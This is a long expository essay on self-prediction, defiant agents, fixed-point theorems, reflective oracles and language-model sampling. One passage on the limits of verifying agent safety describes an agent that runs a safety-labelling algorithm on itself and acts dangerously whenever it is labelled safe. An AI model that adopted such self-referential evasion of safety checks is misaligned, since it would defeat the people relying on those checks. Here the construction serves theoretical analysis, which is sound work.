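# Why self-prediction pushes agents toward randomness, from game theory to language models

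## Forecasts that change what they forecast

Self-prediction is an agent's forecast of its own future action, whether announced or kept private. The agent may be a person, a company or a computer program. Forecasting a natural event usually doesn't change it; an eclipse arrives at the same minute whatever astronomers publish. But a forecast of a choice can change the choice if the agent making it knows the forecast, because the agent can react to it. Some agents react in ways that make any definite forecast of their action wrong, and often only a probabilistic forecast can be right. Logicians, game theorists, decision theorists and researchers who test language models, the systems behind chatbots, have all encountered this problem.

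*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (Askell, 2019) describes a case in which researchers have a machine that predicts what people will do next with 99% accuracy, as long as they have not seen the prediction. One test subject, Bob, is a rebel. If the predicted probability that he will do something is 50% or more, he doesn't do it, and if it is below 50%, he does. When the researchers show Bob a prediction that he has an 80% chance of choosing A over B, he chooses B. When the prediction is 20%, he chooses A. A prediction of exactly 50% also fails, because Bob's rule then makes him certain to refuse A, so the correct probability is 0%. Askell points out that Bob could be both the predictor and the rebel, if he is good at foreseeing his own actions and inclined to do the opposite of what he finally foresees.

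### Response functions and self-consistent forecasts

An agent's policy is the rule that gives its action in each situation. If the rule is probabilistic, each action is a random draw from it. Game theorists, who study choices whose payoffs depend on what others choose, distinguish pure strategies, which pick one action for certain, from mixed strategies, which pick among actions with set probabilities. A tax office follows a pure strategy if it audits every return above some income, and a mixed strategy if it audits each return with a probability of one in twenty.

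Let q be the probability that a forecast gives to A, and let the agent's response function, f(q), be the probability that the agent does A after receiving that forecast. A forecast is self-consistent if f(q) = q, meaning it is still correct after the agent has reacted to it. Such a q is called a fixed point of f, and it lies where the graph of f crosses the diagonal. Treutlein and Hudson use the same construction in *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* for an AI system whose forecasts influence the events it forecasts.

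A defiant agent becomes less likely to do what someone forecasts, while a compliant agent becomes more likely to do it. Bob is strictly defiant. His probability of doing A, f(q), is 1 when the forecast q is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise, so the curve jumps over the diagonal without touching it and he has no self-consistent forecast. If he instead tosses a fair coin when the forecast is exactly 1/2, then f(1/2) = 1/2 and that forecast is correct. It is the only correct one, because he certainly does A after any lower forecast and B after any higher one. Bob's defiance doesn't require him to toss the coin, and without the toss a forecast of 1/2 would be wrong too.

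Most real defiance is presumably weaker than this. For example, an agent with f(q) = 0.9 − 0.5q does A 90% of the time when told that it will certainly do B (q = 0), and 40% of the time when told that it will certainly do A (q = 1). If it is told "60%", it does A 60% of the time, because setting q = 0.9 − 0.5q gives 1.5q = 0.9, so q = 0.6.

A forecaster who did not know the formula could still find 0.6 by trial. If the first forecast is 0, the agent's response is 0.9. Announcing 0.9 brings the response down to 0.45, and announcing 0.45 raises it to 0.675. The next values are 0.5625, about 0.619 and about 0.591. Each error is half the size of the one before and on the other side of 0.6. More generally, Treutlein and Hudson show that this process converges from any starting point if the distance between the responses to any two forecasts is at most a fixed fraction, less than one, of the distance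 between the forecasts. In this example the fraction is one half.

Steeper defiance makes the procedure fail even where a self-consistent forecast exists. For an agent with f(q) = 1.5 − 2q, cut off at 0 and 1, the forecast 1/2 is self-consistent. But a forecaster who starts at 0.51 gets 0.48, then 0.54, 0.42, 0.66 and 0.18, and then alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Revising in small steps fixes this. Treutlein and Hudson prove that sufficiently small revisions settle on a nearby fixed point if f is smooth there with a slope below 1. A smoothly defiant agent meets the slope condition because its slope is never positive. In this example, a forecaster who moved a tenth of the way toward each new response would approach 1/2 without overshooting.

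By contrast, an agent that complies with forecasts doesn't need to randomize. If it does A whenever the forecast probability of A is above 1/2 and B whenever it is below, then forecasts of 0 and 1 are both self-consistent. For example, someone who goes to parties when expected to go and stays home when expected to stay confirms either forecast. If the agent also tosses a fair coin at exactly 1/2, that forecast is self-consistent too, but it is fragile, because announcing 0.51 instead would make A certain.

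The effect is easier to see by comparing agents that start from the same inclination. The mildly defiant agent above does A with probability 0.65 when the forecast is 0.5. An agent that ignored forecasts and did A with probability 0.65 would have a self-consistent forecast of 0.65. Defiance lowers the self-consistent forecast to 0.6, nearer to a coin toss. A mildly compliant agent with the same starting point, f(q) = 0.4 + 0.5q, has a self-consistent forecast of 0.8, nearer to certainty. Self-prediction can therefore make behaviour more or less random. The direction depends on the slope of the response function, and the size of the change also depends on how random the agent was before any forecast.

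*A Reconsideration of the Theory of Social Predictions* presents an economic model of public forecasts in which a crowd can contain both "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers", who do what they expect others to do. In this model, a correct public prediction is possible if a correct private one is, even with a significant share of hermits. For a given agent, fixed-point theorems guarantee at least one self-consistent forecast whenever f has no jumps.

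### Three things called randomness

Calling an agent's action random when its self-consistent forecast is 0.6 could mean several things. It could mean that the process that produces the action could have produced a different one in the same circumstances. It could mean that the agent is uncertain what it will do, so its credence (degree of belief) in "I will do A" is strictly between 0 and 1. Or it could mean that others can't predict the action.

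The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* treats chance as a feature of the process behind an outcome. A coin placed heads up shows the same face as a coin that landed heads after a toss, but only the tossed coin shows it by chance. Credence is a state of a believer, so two people can have different credences about the same coin. Eagle (2005), in *Randomness is Unpredictability*, proposes that randomness is a special case of a process being unpredictable.

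In simple cases the three match. The Principal Principle, which the philosopher David Lewis formulated in 1980, connects chance to credence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Chance versus Randomness*, a reasonable person who knows the chance of an outcome, and nothing else relevant, should be exactly that confident of it. An agent that has decided to let a device choose A with probability 0.6 should therefore have credence 0.6 that it will do A, and so should an observer who knows about the device. Once the agent has seen the device's result, the agent is certain what it will do, while the observer is still uncertain. An observer can also be more certain than the agent, as when a man is sincerely undecided about a job offer but his wife already knows that he will take it.

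Bob follows a fixed rule, so a bystander who can see the number on the screen knows exactly what he will do. The bystander's forecast succeeds because Bob never hears it. Only the forecast that Bob reads must fail, and its failure is not evidence that anything in him is random.

A balanced record can also be predictable. A chance process can give an orderly result, and Thomas Icard, a philosopher at Stanford, adds that there may be ways to get disorderly objects "other than by chance". Language models can produce balance without chance. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) had six models play matching pennies, a game in which one player wants to match the other's choice and the other wants to differ. In the symmetric version, Google's Gemma 4 reasoned before answering and, as the matching player, picked the action listed first in all 1,440 replies. Foster had listed each action first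 in half of the prompts, so each was chosen 50% of the time. Anyone who had read the prompt could have predicted the model's choice, though the totals alone might suggest that it had tossed a coin.

In a separate task, Foster told the models to choose between two letters with equal probability, ten times in a row, and showed them their earlier choices. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each letter. A fair coin would be expected to produce about 12 such sequences out of 48. Gemma 4 and four of the other models switched letters in 80 to 99% of consecutive decisions, compared with about half for a fair coin. An opponent who noticed the alternation could have guessed most of their next choices.

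### How a language model produces an action

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, separate two steps that people often treat as one. First, the neural network takes the text so far and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Then a decoder, which is ordinary software outside the network, selects one token. Selecting it at random according to the probabilities is called sampling. The decoder adds the token to the text, and the process repeats.

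Their running example is a customer-support agent with four possible next steps: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification or deny the request. The network gives these the scores 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The probability of an option with score z is exp(z/T) divided by the sum of exp(z/T) over all the options, where T is the temperature, which sets how spread out the distribution is. The table gives Hydari and Iqbal's probabilities at three temperatures and the entropy of each distribution.

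| Temperature | Look up | Escalate | Clarify | Deny | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 | 1.39 |
| 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 | 1.78 |

Entropy measures how evenly probability is spread across the options. It is the sum of each probability multiplied by its base-2 logarithm, with the sign reversed. It is zero when one option is certain and 1 bit for a fair coin, and with four options it cannot exceed 2 bits. The mildly defiant agent has 0.97 bits at its forecast of 0.6, which makes it almost as random as a fair coin, while the compliant agent has 0.72 bits at 0.8. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) explains that a temperature above 1 raises a model's entropy and a temperature below 1 lowers it. At very high temperatures, all tokens become equally likely. But temperature never changes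 the order of the options, so it cannot turn a 60/40 preference into a 40/60 one.

To sample, the decoder lays the probabilities end to end on the line from 0 to 1 and generates a number in that range. At temperature 1, the first stretch, for looking up the order, ends at 0.637, so the number 0.70 falls just past it and the agent escalates the case. At temperature 0.5, that stretch is longer, so the same number falls inside it and the agent looks up the order. Another program then parses the finished text into an action, so changing one token can change the action.

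The number used to sample each token comes from a pseudo-random generator, a deterministic algorithm that starts from a value called a seed. With the same seed, text and numerical conditions, the draws repeat exactly. It is therefore debatable whether sampling is strictly random, but no one can predict the draws without the seed. The network normally lacks the seed too, and it finishes calculating the distribution before the draw. At best, a model could forecast its next token by reporting the probabilities correctly.

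In longer outputs, the randomness may enter early. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Hydari and Iqbal note that this reasoning is also a sequence of tokens that the decoder may sample. A model can be nearly certain of its answer by the time it finishes reasoning, yet answer differently on the next run because its reasoning was different. In that case, the entropy of the last token is a poor measure of the policy's randomness, which is how much the model's actions vary across runs.

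*Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) distinguishes the distribution that the decoder samples from, which depends on the temperature, from the log-probabilities that modern serving software returns. A researcher who computes entropy from the returned values may be measuring the model's unscaled distribution instead of the one it samples from.

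At temperature zero, the decoder by convention always takes the most probable token, a method called greedy decoding. This removes random sampling, but a commercial service may still give different answers to the same prompt. Servers process many users' requests in batches, and the makeup of a batch can slightly alter the arithmetic. Hydari and Iqbal explain that if two tokens are almost tied, a tiny change can reverse their order, and everything after that token may differ.

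Users of the newest commercial models often cannot set the temperature. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the setting from their requests unless they have turned reasoning off, which they cannot do with GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* warn that the setting can cause an error with Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026. Foster ran three models with downloadable weights on his own hardware so that he could vary the temperature.

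## Logical arguments that a defiant agent cannot predict itself

The machine that failed with Bob was 99% accurate, and no improvement would be enough to make it succeed. This follows from a diagonal argument, a form of proof that goes back to Georg Cantor in 1891.

Suppose that a program called Predictor can read the description of any agent and report whether the agent will do A or B, and that it always finishes and is always right. A programmer could then write an agent called Rebel, which runs Predictor on Rebel's own description and does the opposite of whatever Predictor reports. Rebel always finishes, because Predictor does. Predictor is therefore wrong about Rebel, which contradicts the assumption that it is always right, so Predictor can't exist.

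The logician Stephen Kleene proved that a program can have access to its own complete description, even though the description would seem to need a description of itself, and so on. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) applies this result to algorithms that label AI agents safe or unsafe. For any such algorithm, there is an agent that runs the algorithm on itself, then requests a harmless program if the label is "unsafe" and a dangerous one if the label is "safe". The algorithm is therefore wrong about this agent on every input.

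Alan Turing's 1936 result on the halting problem has the same structure. The problem is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop or run forever. Dorst explains in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* that if one program could solve it, a second program could use the first to predict its own behavior, then run forever if the prediction was "stops" and stop if the prediction was "runs forever".

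Real decisions have deadlines, though, and anyone can find out what a program with a deadline will do by running it and waiting. Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, shows that no general method can always predict the result faster. The argument uses a table with a numbered row for every decider and a numbered column for every yes-or-no question. Each cell holds the decider's answer within a time limit, and no answer in time counts as no. On the diagonal, each decider answers the question that shares its number. A rule that reverses every answer on the diagonal differs from each row in at least one cell, so no decider can compute it within the limit. But anyone who could work out any cell within the limit could also compute the rule, by reversing the answer. So a general method of predicting deciders must sometimes take longer than the deciders themselves. The rule is still computable,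 in at most about the square of the time limit.

Lloyd concludes that deciders can't in general know their decisions before they have finished deciding. This limits methods meant to work for every decider. Lloyd accepts that an agent may still foresee many of its own choices.

None of these proofs relies on chance. *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) constructs a version for a quantum experiment, in which the predictor must state by a deadline which bit the experiment will record. The paper attributes the predictor's failure to self-reference rather than to quantum indeterminacy.

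*Does deliberation limit prediction?* separates three assumptions behind the contradiction: that one process predicts every process correctly, that another always defies the prediction it receives, and that the two can be combined. People resolve the halting problem by giving up the first assumption, and the grandfather paradox, where a time traveller tries to kill his own grandfather, by giving up the second. Askell suggests that defiance could also fail in self-prediction. If Bob can't avoid accurately forecasting his action between settling on it and performing it, he can't defy that forecast.

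### Popper, MacKay and Scriven

Philosophers reached similar conclusions about people and machines. In *Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics* (1950), Karl Popper argued that a predicting machine can't fully predict its own future, whether or not it is defiant. Rummens and Cuypers identify three arguments in Popper's paper in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (2009). Two are that a machine can't describe its own describing and that it can't hold enough information about itself to make accurate predictions. The third uses Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which limit what a formal system can prove about its own consistency. Popper imagines asking a machine whether it will later be able to answer a question about the consistency of the information it will have by then.

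Rummens and Cuypers reply that an engineer could build a machine that prints an error message whenever it receives a mathematical question, and this message would be easy to predict. The arguments about self-description are harder to dismiss, but they concern complete and precise predictions, so a machine might still predict one of its choices correctly without a full description of itself.

Donald MacKay, who studied the brain, was more interested in what a person could believe. In *Man as a Mechanism* (MacKay, 1960), a scientist can see everything in your brain and writes down what will happen there. If the description is about your breathing, reading it may excite you and change your breathing. The scientist can allow for this and write a self-consistent forecast, one that will be accurate once you have read it. But MacKay argues that the scientist can't do this for the part of your brain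 that will register the description, because believing the description would change what it describes. The scientist may be right as long as he keeps the description to himself, but you "would be wrong to believe" it. MacKay concludes that what will happen in that part of your brain is logically indeterminate for you, even if your brain is entirely mechanical.

This argument doesn't require defiance, but it shows less about choices than about brain states. A forecast that you will accept a job is much less detailed than a description of your brain, so it could remain correct even if reading it changed your brain, just as a compliant agent's forecasts remain correct. MacKay also held that a claim isn't simply true if the person it concerns would be wrong to believe it. Rummens and Cuypers object that, on this view, statements about people's future actions would be neither true nor false, which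 they find highly implausible.

*An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (Scriven, 1965) makes defiance an explicit assumption. Its chooser values making an unpredicted choice more than getting the best option instead of the worst. He has all the predictor's information, and the time and equipment to work out what it implies before he must choose. If it implies that he will choose a particular option, he will work this out, realise that the predictor expects it, and choose something else. The information therefore implies either a false prediction or no prediction.

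Scriven's argument does not depend on whether the predictor reveals the prediction. He accepts that psychologists can often predict correctly by hiding their predictions from their subjects, but claims that in this case there is no correct prediction to hide: "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not."

Scriven also argues that a chooser who can't work out the prediction should use a randomiser, which gives the predictor one chance in n of guessing correctly among n options. But if he can work it out, he does better by violating it, because then the predictor never succeeds. With two options, tossing a coin would lose half the value of surprise. So an agent whose only aim is to defy a forecast has no reason to randomise if it knows the forecast and can react in time.

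Scriven argues that the chooser can falsify probabilistic forecasts too, in reply to the objection that such a forecast could remain correct after being made public. If the forecast is that he will pick from a group of options r% of the time, he can pick from it (100 − r)% of the time. This works for every value of r except 50, where his rule makes the forecast correct. He would need a rule with a jump in it, like Bob's, to falsify that forecast as well.

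### How much calculation each side can do

In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), Lewis and Richardson point out that Scriven's argument tacitly assumes that the predictor and the chooser can both finish their calculations. But how much calculation each needs depends on how much the other does, because the predictor has to work out what the chooser will do, while the chooser has to duplicate the predictor's calculation and then react to it.

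For example, suppose the predictor can only succeed by simulating the chooser's deliberation, and has a million steps to do it. To defy the prediction, the chooser must repeat the predictor's whole calculation and then do the opposite, which takes more than a million steps. His deliberation is then too long for the predictor to simulate. If he has fewer steps, he can't finish repeating the calculation, so the predictor can be right. The predictor and the chooser therefore can't both finish their calculations.

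Lewis and Richardson accept that for any predictor there could be a chooser who escapes it, and that for any chooser there could be a predictor with enough computing power to predict them. They reject Scriven's stronger claim that some possible chooser could escape every predictor. Scriven could rescue this claim by giving the chooser unlimited time, but they show that such a chooser would have to be able to calculate forever, which they consider impossible even in principle.

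A predictor can need only a small computational advantage over the chooser. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) points out that a program that takes n^2.0001 steps on an input of size n can simulate any program that takes n² steps. The predictor could seal its forecast in an envelope for the chooser to open after choosing. It could also send an encrypted forecast and withhold the key until after the choice, which would prove that it hadn't changed its answer.

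Rummens and Cuypers think Lewis and Richardson miss the point, because the contradiction doesn't depend on speed. In their version, a predictor must print 0 or 1 at a set time, and a device later receives the printout and does the opposite. If P is the prediction and A the action, a correct prediction requires P = A, but the device guarantees A = not-P. This would mean P = not-P, which is impossible. Their argument holds when the device receives the forecast, since reversing it takes almost no calculation. But Scriven's chooser has to work out the forecast without being told it, and Lewis and Richardson's objection still seems decisive in that case.

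Self-prediction resembles disclosing a forecast to the agent it describes, because an agent can't hide a forecast from itself unless it keeps the forecast away from whatever part of it makes the decision. If the forecast reaches that part in time, a defiant agent will falsify it.

### Determinism survives the paradox

Philosophers call the conflict between a perfect predictor and a defiant device the paradox of predictability. Takács argues that the paradox refutes scientific determinism, the view that the laws of nature and the past make the whole future predictable. But the defiant device can be completely deterministic. Dorst describes one that anyone could build from simple parts. It has a red light and a green light, and it turns on whichever one the prediction did not name.

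Rummens and Cuypers show how such a case fits into a deterministic world. Suppose that their predictor prints 0 whenever it can't find a solution. The device then does 1. An observer outside the universe could foresee both events, and so could the predictor. But although the predictor can work out that the device will do 1, printing 1 would make the device do 0, so it can't give the device a correct answer. They explain that a printed prediction is a physical event with effects in the universe, while the outside observer's prediction has no effects there.

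Recent work is mostly about why a predictor inside the universe can't know enough to succeed in such an encounter. The philosopher Jenann Ismael has proposed two answers. According to Dorst, one is that the predictor can't know certain facts about the initial conditions. Dorst defends the other, which relies on the view that laws of nature are summaries of everything that ever happens, including future events. On that view, a predictor with a defiant device in its future can't already know all the laws. Dorst concedes that there may be nothing to explain beyond the logical impossibility of the encounter, much as computer scientists don't ask what prevents a program from solving the halting problem. Both sides agree that a correct forecast can't be disclosed to a defiant device, and both can accept that the device is deterministic.

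### Agents that defy their own proofs

Some theorists have designed agents to defy their own predictions. These agents are idealised programs that know their own source code and choose by proving theorems. For each possible action, such an agent looks for a proof that "if I do this, my payoff will be that", and then takes the action with the best payoff it has found.

In standard logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. If the agent will not do A, then "if I do A, I will get nothing" is true, and so is "if I do A, I will get a billion dollars". An agent that proves "I will not do A" can therefore prove anything about what would happen if it did A, so it can no longer compare its options sensibly.

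Vladimir Nesov's *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (2012) illustrates this with Newcomb's problem. An agent can take only a closed box, or take both it and a second box containing $1,000. The closed box holds $1,000,000 if a predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. In Nesov's version, the predictor runs the agent's program. An agent that takes only the closed box therefore gets $1,000,000, and an agent that takes both gets $1,000. Both conditional statements can be proved without knowing how the agent decides.

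But suppose that the agent takes both boxes. Then "if I take one box, I will get $0" is also true, because the agent doesn't take one box. If the agent proves this statement before the sensible one, it will compare $0 with $1,000 and take both boxes, which makes the statement true. The proof is formally valid but spurious, because it depends on the agent not taking the action it describes.

Nesov's remedy is a "diagonal step", which makes the agent do A if it ever proves that it will not do A. In the simpler version, which Nesov calls countable, the agent has an oracle that can immediately tell it whether its logical system proves any given statement. Before choosing, the agent asks the oracle whether the system proves, for any action, that the agent won't take it. If the answer is yes, the agent takes that action at once. If the system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements,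 it can't prove "I will not take one box", because the agent would then take one box and the theorem would be false. The same is true of every other action, so the agent never has to carry out the diagonal step.

A real program has no such oracle. In the finite version, the agent searches for proofs in order of length and contradicts any prediction about its action that it finds within a set number of steps. Suppose the sensible proofs about both options have length at most L, and so does a spurious proof that one-boxing pays $0. Combining the spurious proof with the proof that one-boxing pays $1,000,000 would prove that the agent doesn't take one box, since the payoff can't be both. This combined proof would be only slightly longer than 2L, so Nesov sets the number of steps high enough to include proofs of that length. If the agent found the combined proof, it would contradict it by taking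 one box, which can't happen if the system is sound. So no spurious proof that short exists, and the agent takes one box.

A reader of Nesov's post objected that extending the protected period changes the agent's program, which could also lengthen the relevant proofs. Nesov agreed that this could happen in other cases, and that the method works only if some value of L stays large enough after the change. Such a value exists in the Newcomb example because the sensible proofs don't depend on the agent's program.

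Nesov's agent is deterministic, and someone with enough computing power could run it and see that it will take one box. The agent itself can't prove this before it decides, although it can still prove what would follow from each choice, which Nesov also considers necessary for cooperation with other agents. Its ignorance avoids the contradiction without randomness, but leaves open whether it should have credences about its choice. Randomness isn't needed here because the logical system doesn't have to prove anything about the action, whereas a reflective oracle has to answer. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a machine that does the opposite of what its oracle reports, so the oracle can remain consistent only by tossing a fair coin.

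## Fixed points: how probability restores a consistent forecast

Economists studied a milder form of defiance long before anyone built a machine like Dorst's. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern, who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, argued that nobody could forecast an economy, because people would react to any authoritative forecast and so make it wrong. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) responded in *The Predictability of Social Events*, which studied prices. Herbert Simon responded the same year with a paper on elections, where a published poll may win votes for the leader (a bandwagon effect) or for the candidate who is behind (an underdog effect). They concluded that at least one possible forecast will come true if published, provided that the outcome has fixed limits and depends continuously on the forecast, meaning that a slight change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

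Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, explain the one-dimensional case with a pencil line drawn across a square. The forecast runs along the bottom of the square and the outcome up the side. Any unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge must touch the diagonal, where forecast and outcome are equal.

To prove that a consistent forecast exists, let f(q) be the candidate's share of the vote after a forecast of q, and let g(q) = f(q) − q. At q = 0, g is at least 0, because a share can't be negative. At q = 1, g is at most 0, because a share can't exceed 1. If f is continuous, so is g, and by the intermediate value theorem g(q) = 0 for some q, which means f(q) = q. If f never increases, as with a defiant agent, g is strictly decreasing, so there is only one such q.

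Finding this forecast can be much harder than proving that it exists. Suppose that farmers who expect a high price plant more wheat, so that a bushel sells for $12 minus the price they expected. If they fully believe the published forecast, the correct forecast is $6. But if they average it with last year's price of $4, a forecast of $6 leads them to expect $5, and wheat sells for $7. The correct forecast is now about $6.67. *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Social Predictions* argues that forecasters may never find the correct forecast in Grunberg and Modigliani's model, because they need to know every equation in it, including how far suppliers will believe them.

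Economists have also disagreed about how often a consistent forecast exists. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, held that most self-defeating public predictions have at least one correct alternative. But Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of exchange under uncertainty, a statistically correct forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved.

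Prices and vote shares can change by small amounts, but a single choice between A and B can't. If an agent responds to every forecast with a definite action, f takes only the values 0 and 1, so it is continuous only if it is constant. An agent that reacts to forecasts and never randomises therefore has a jump in f, and the 1954 argument doesn't apply to it. The argument does apply to an individual whose probability of doing A changes smoothly with the forecast. It can also apply approximately to a large crowd of people like Bob, if their jumps come at different forecasts.

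### Brouwer's and Kakutani's theorems

L. E. J. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem covers forecasts of many quantities at once. It applies to a nonempty set of points in a finite-dimensional space if the set is bounded, closed (it includes its own edge) and convex (it includes the straight line between any two of its points). Any continuous function from such a set into itself maps at least one point to itself.

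Each assumption is needed. Adding 1 to every number moves every point on the number line, which is unbounded. A quarter turn moves every point of a ring, which isn't convex. Halving the distance to 1 moves every number in the interval from 0 up to but not including 1, because 1 is the only number that would stay put.

*When wishful thinking works*, a post developing an idea of Scott Garrabrant's, applies the theorem to an agent whose beliefs affect whether they are true. The possible probability distributions over a finite list of claims form a closed, bounded and convex set. If the true probabilities depend continuously on the agent's beliefs, at least one set of beliefs is therefore correct if the agent holds it. There may be several such sets. For example, a placebo might cure a patient who expects it to work and do nothing for one who doesn't, even if both know it is a placebo. The post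 recommends believing the self-consistent forecast with the best expected consequences.

Brouwer's theorem doesn't apply to Bob because his response jumps from 1 to 0 at a forecast of 1/2. Shizuo Kakutani's theorem covers functions that assign each point a set of permitted responses. The points must form the same kind of set as in Brouwer's theorem, and each set of responses must be nonempty and convex. The graph must also be closed, which means that if a sequence of forecasts approaches a limit, and permitted responses to them also approach a limit, the second limit is a permitted response to the first. Under these conditions, some forecast is among its own permitted responses.

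To apply this to Bob, we keep his response at 1 for forecasts below 1/2 and at 0 for forecasts above it, but allow every number from 0 to 1 when the forecast is exactly 1/2. This fills the jump with a vertical line, which meets the diagonal at 1/2. If we allowed only 0 and 1 there, the graph would be closed, but the set of responses would not be convex and neither response would match the forecast. Convexity is therefore the assumption that lets Bob randomise. The theorem shows only that a response of 1/2 is allowed, so Bob must still toss the coin for the forecast to be right.

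For agents that won't randomize, *When wishful thinking works* suggests adding to the forecast a small random error that the agent doesn't know. If Bob is equally likely to read 0.499 or 0.501, he does A half the time without tossing a coin himself. A forecast of about 1/2 is right before the error is known, but his action is certain once he has read the number.

### Reflective oracles

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) uses a version of Kakutani's theorem to let programs predict programs like themselves. Its opening example is a game of matching pennies between two programs that have each other's source code. If each tries to predict the other by running it, every simulation starts another one, and neither program ever chooses. An oracle for the halting problem wouldn't help, because it answers questions only about ordinary programs, and the players would be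 programs with access to the oracle.

A reflective oracle, O, answers questions about programs that can consult O themselves. A query consists of a program M, which must return 0 or 1 and finish with probability 1, and a fraction p between 0 and 1. It asks, "Does M return 1 with probability above p?" The oracle answers 1 for yes and 0 for no, and it must meet two conditions:

- If M returns 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle always answers 1.
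- If M returns 1 with probability less than p, the oracle always answers 0.

If the probability is exactly p, neither condition applies, and the oracle may answer at random with any odds. Fallenstein and colleagues also assume that separate calls are independent, even when they repeat the same query.

The program M = 1 − O(M, 0.5) queries the oracle on whether M will probably return 1, then does the opposite. Let x be the probability that the oracle answers 1, so that M returns 1 with probability 1 − x. If 1 − x were above 0.5, the first condition would require x = 1, but then 1 − x would be 0. If 1 − x were below 0.5, the second condition would require x = 0, but then 1 − x would be 1. This leaves only x = 0.5, where the oracle answers at random and M returns 1 half the time, without contradiction.

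All of M's randomness comes from the oracle, and the probabilities depend on the threshold in the query. If M queried the oracle with a threshold of 0.3 instead and still did the opposite, consistency would require 1 − x = 0.3, so the oracle would have to return 1 with probability 0.7. For a compliant program, M = O(M, 0.5), the oracle can always return 1, always return 0 or toss a fair coin. Each policy is correct because M outputs whatever the oracle returns. These policies match the three self-consistent forecasts for the compliant agent who goes to parties when expected to and tosses a coin at exactly 1/2.

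Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a reflective oracle exists for all queries at once. Their proof considers assignments that give every query a probability of the answer 1 and every program a probability of returning 1, and it defines a set of permitted successors for each assignment. A program's new probability is calculated from its first step and the old probabilities. For example, a program that begins by tossing a fair coin gets the average of the old probabilities for its two possible next states. A query's new probability must be 1 if the program's old probability was above the query's threshold p, and 0 if it was below. If the program's old probability was exactly p, any value from 0 to 1 is permitted, as at Bob's jump. These rules satisfy the assumptions of an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem, so some assignment is its own permitted successor, and that assignment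 describes a reflective oracle.

#### From oracles to games

An agent can use the oracle to choose between actions 0 and 1. Scale its utilities to lie between 0 and 1, and let u(0) and u(1) be the expected utilities of the two actions. The agent writes a program E that returns 1 with probability (u(1) − u(0) + 1)/2, which is above one half exactly when action 1 is better. It then queries the oracle about E with p = 1/2 and takes the action the oracle returns. For example, suppose action 0 pays $20, with a utility of 1, and action 1 pays $15, with a utility of 0.75. E then returns 1 with probability 0.375, so the oracle answers 0 and the agent takes the $20. If the two actions are equally good, the oracle may answer at random, which doesn't lower the agent's expected utility.

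E can contain a model of other agents that choose in the same way. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the agents' choice probabilities form a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone, if and only if the oracle meets the two conditions for the agents' queries. In the only equilibrium of matching pennies, each player chooses each side half the time, so the oracle must answer each player's query at random with equal odds. In a game with several equilibria, each one corresponds to some reflective oracle. The oracle the agents share therefore determines which equilibrium they play, so the agents don't solve the problem of agreeing on one.

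Conversely, for a finite list of queries that refer only to one another and make a limited number of calls, Fallenstein and colleagues construct a game whose equilibria give consistent answers. The defiant program M yields a game with three players. The main player earns 0.5 for choosing 0, and for choosing 1 it earns an amount equal to the probability that M returns 1. The second player has to copy the main player's odds, and the third player's role is to punish the second if it doesn't.

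#### Can anything compute a reflective oracle?

No ordinary program can be a reflective oracle, but some reflective oracles are limit-computable. A program can produce an endless series of estimates that converge on such an oracle's probability of each answer, although an observer can't tell how close the latest estimate is. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved this in 2016 for programs with two possible outputs. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues extended the result to any finite number of outputs in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2024). Programs that use such an oracle can play every strategy whose probabilities an ordinary program can calculate to any chosen precision, and every strategy they can play is limit-computable.

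A program with access to the oracle can estimate its own probability of returning 1. It asks whether the probability is above or below 1/2, then 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, halving the range each time. But it can't find out whether the probability exactly equals some p, because the oracle may answer either way when the two are equal. Bob's rule depends on such exact equality, since it treats a forecast of 1/2 differently from anything slightly lower.

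Wyeth and colleagues use these oracles to solve a problem about learning in games. A Bayesian player, who starts with beliefs about an opponent's strategy and updates them by the rules of probability, will learn to predict the opponent if those beliefs give the actual strategy a probability above zero. But it is hard to find a large class of strategies that also contains each player's best response to being unsure which strategy in the class the opponent is using. John Nachbar had already proved this impossible for classes in which every random strategy has a deterministic counterpart that uses only actions the random one takes with at least some minimum probability.

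A diagonal argument shows how the oracle-based class avoids the problem. Given a list of all the programs, a strategy can ask the oracle in round t what the t-th program would do, then do the opposite. If the t-th program is deterministic, the strategy must differ from it in that round. So no deterministic program can always choose an action that this strategy might take. When Bayesian players with suitable beliefs over the class repeat a known game indefinitely, they end up playing close to an approximate Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care almost entirely about the current round end up randomising about evenly.

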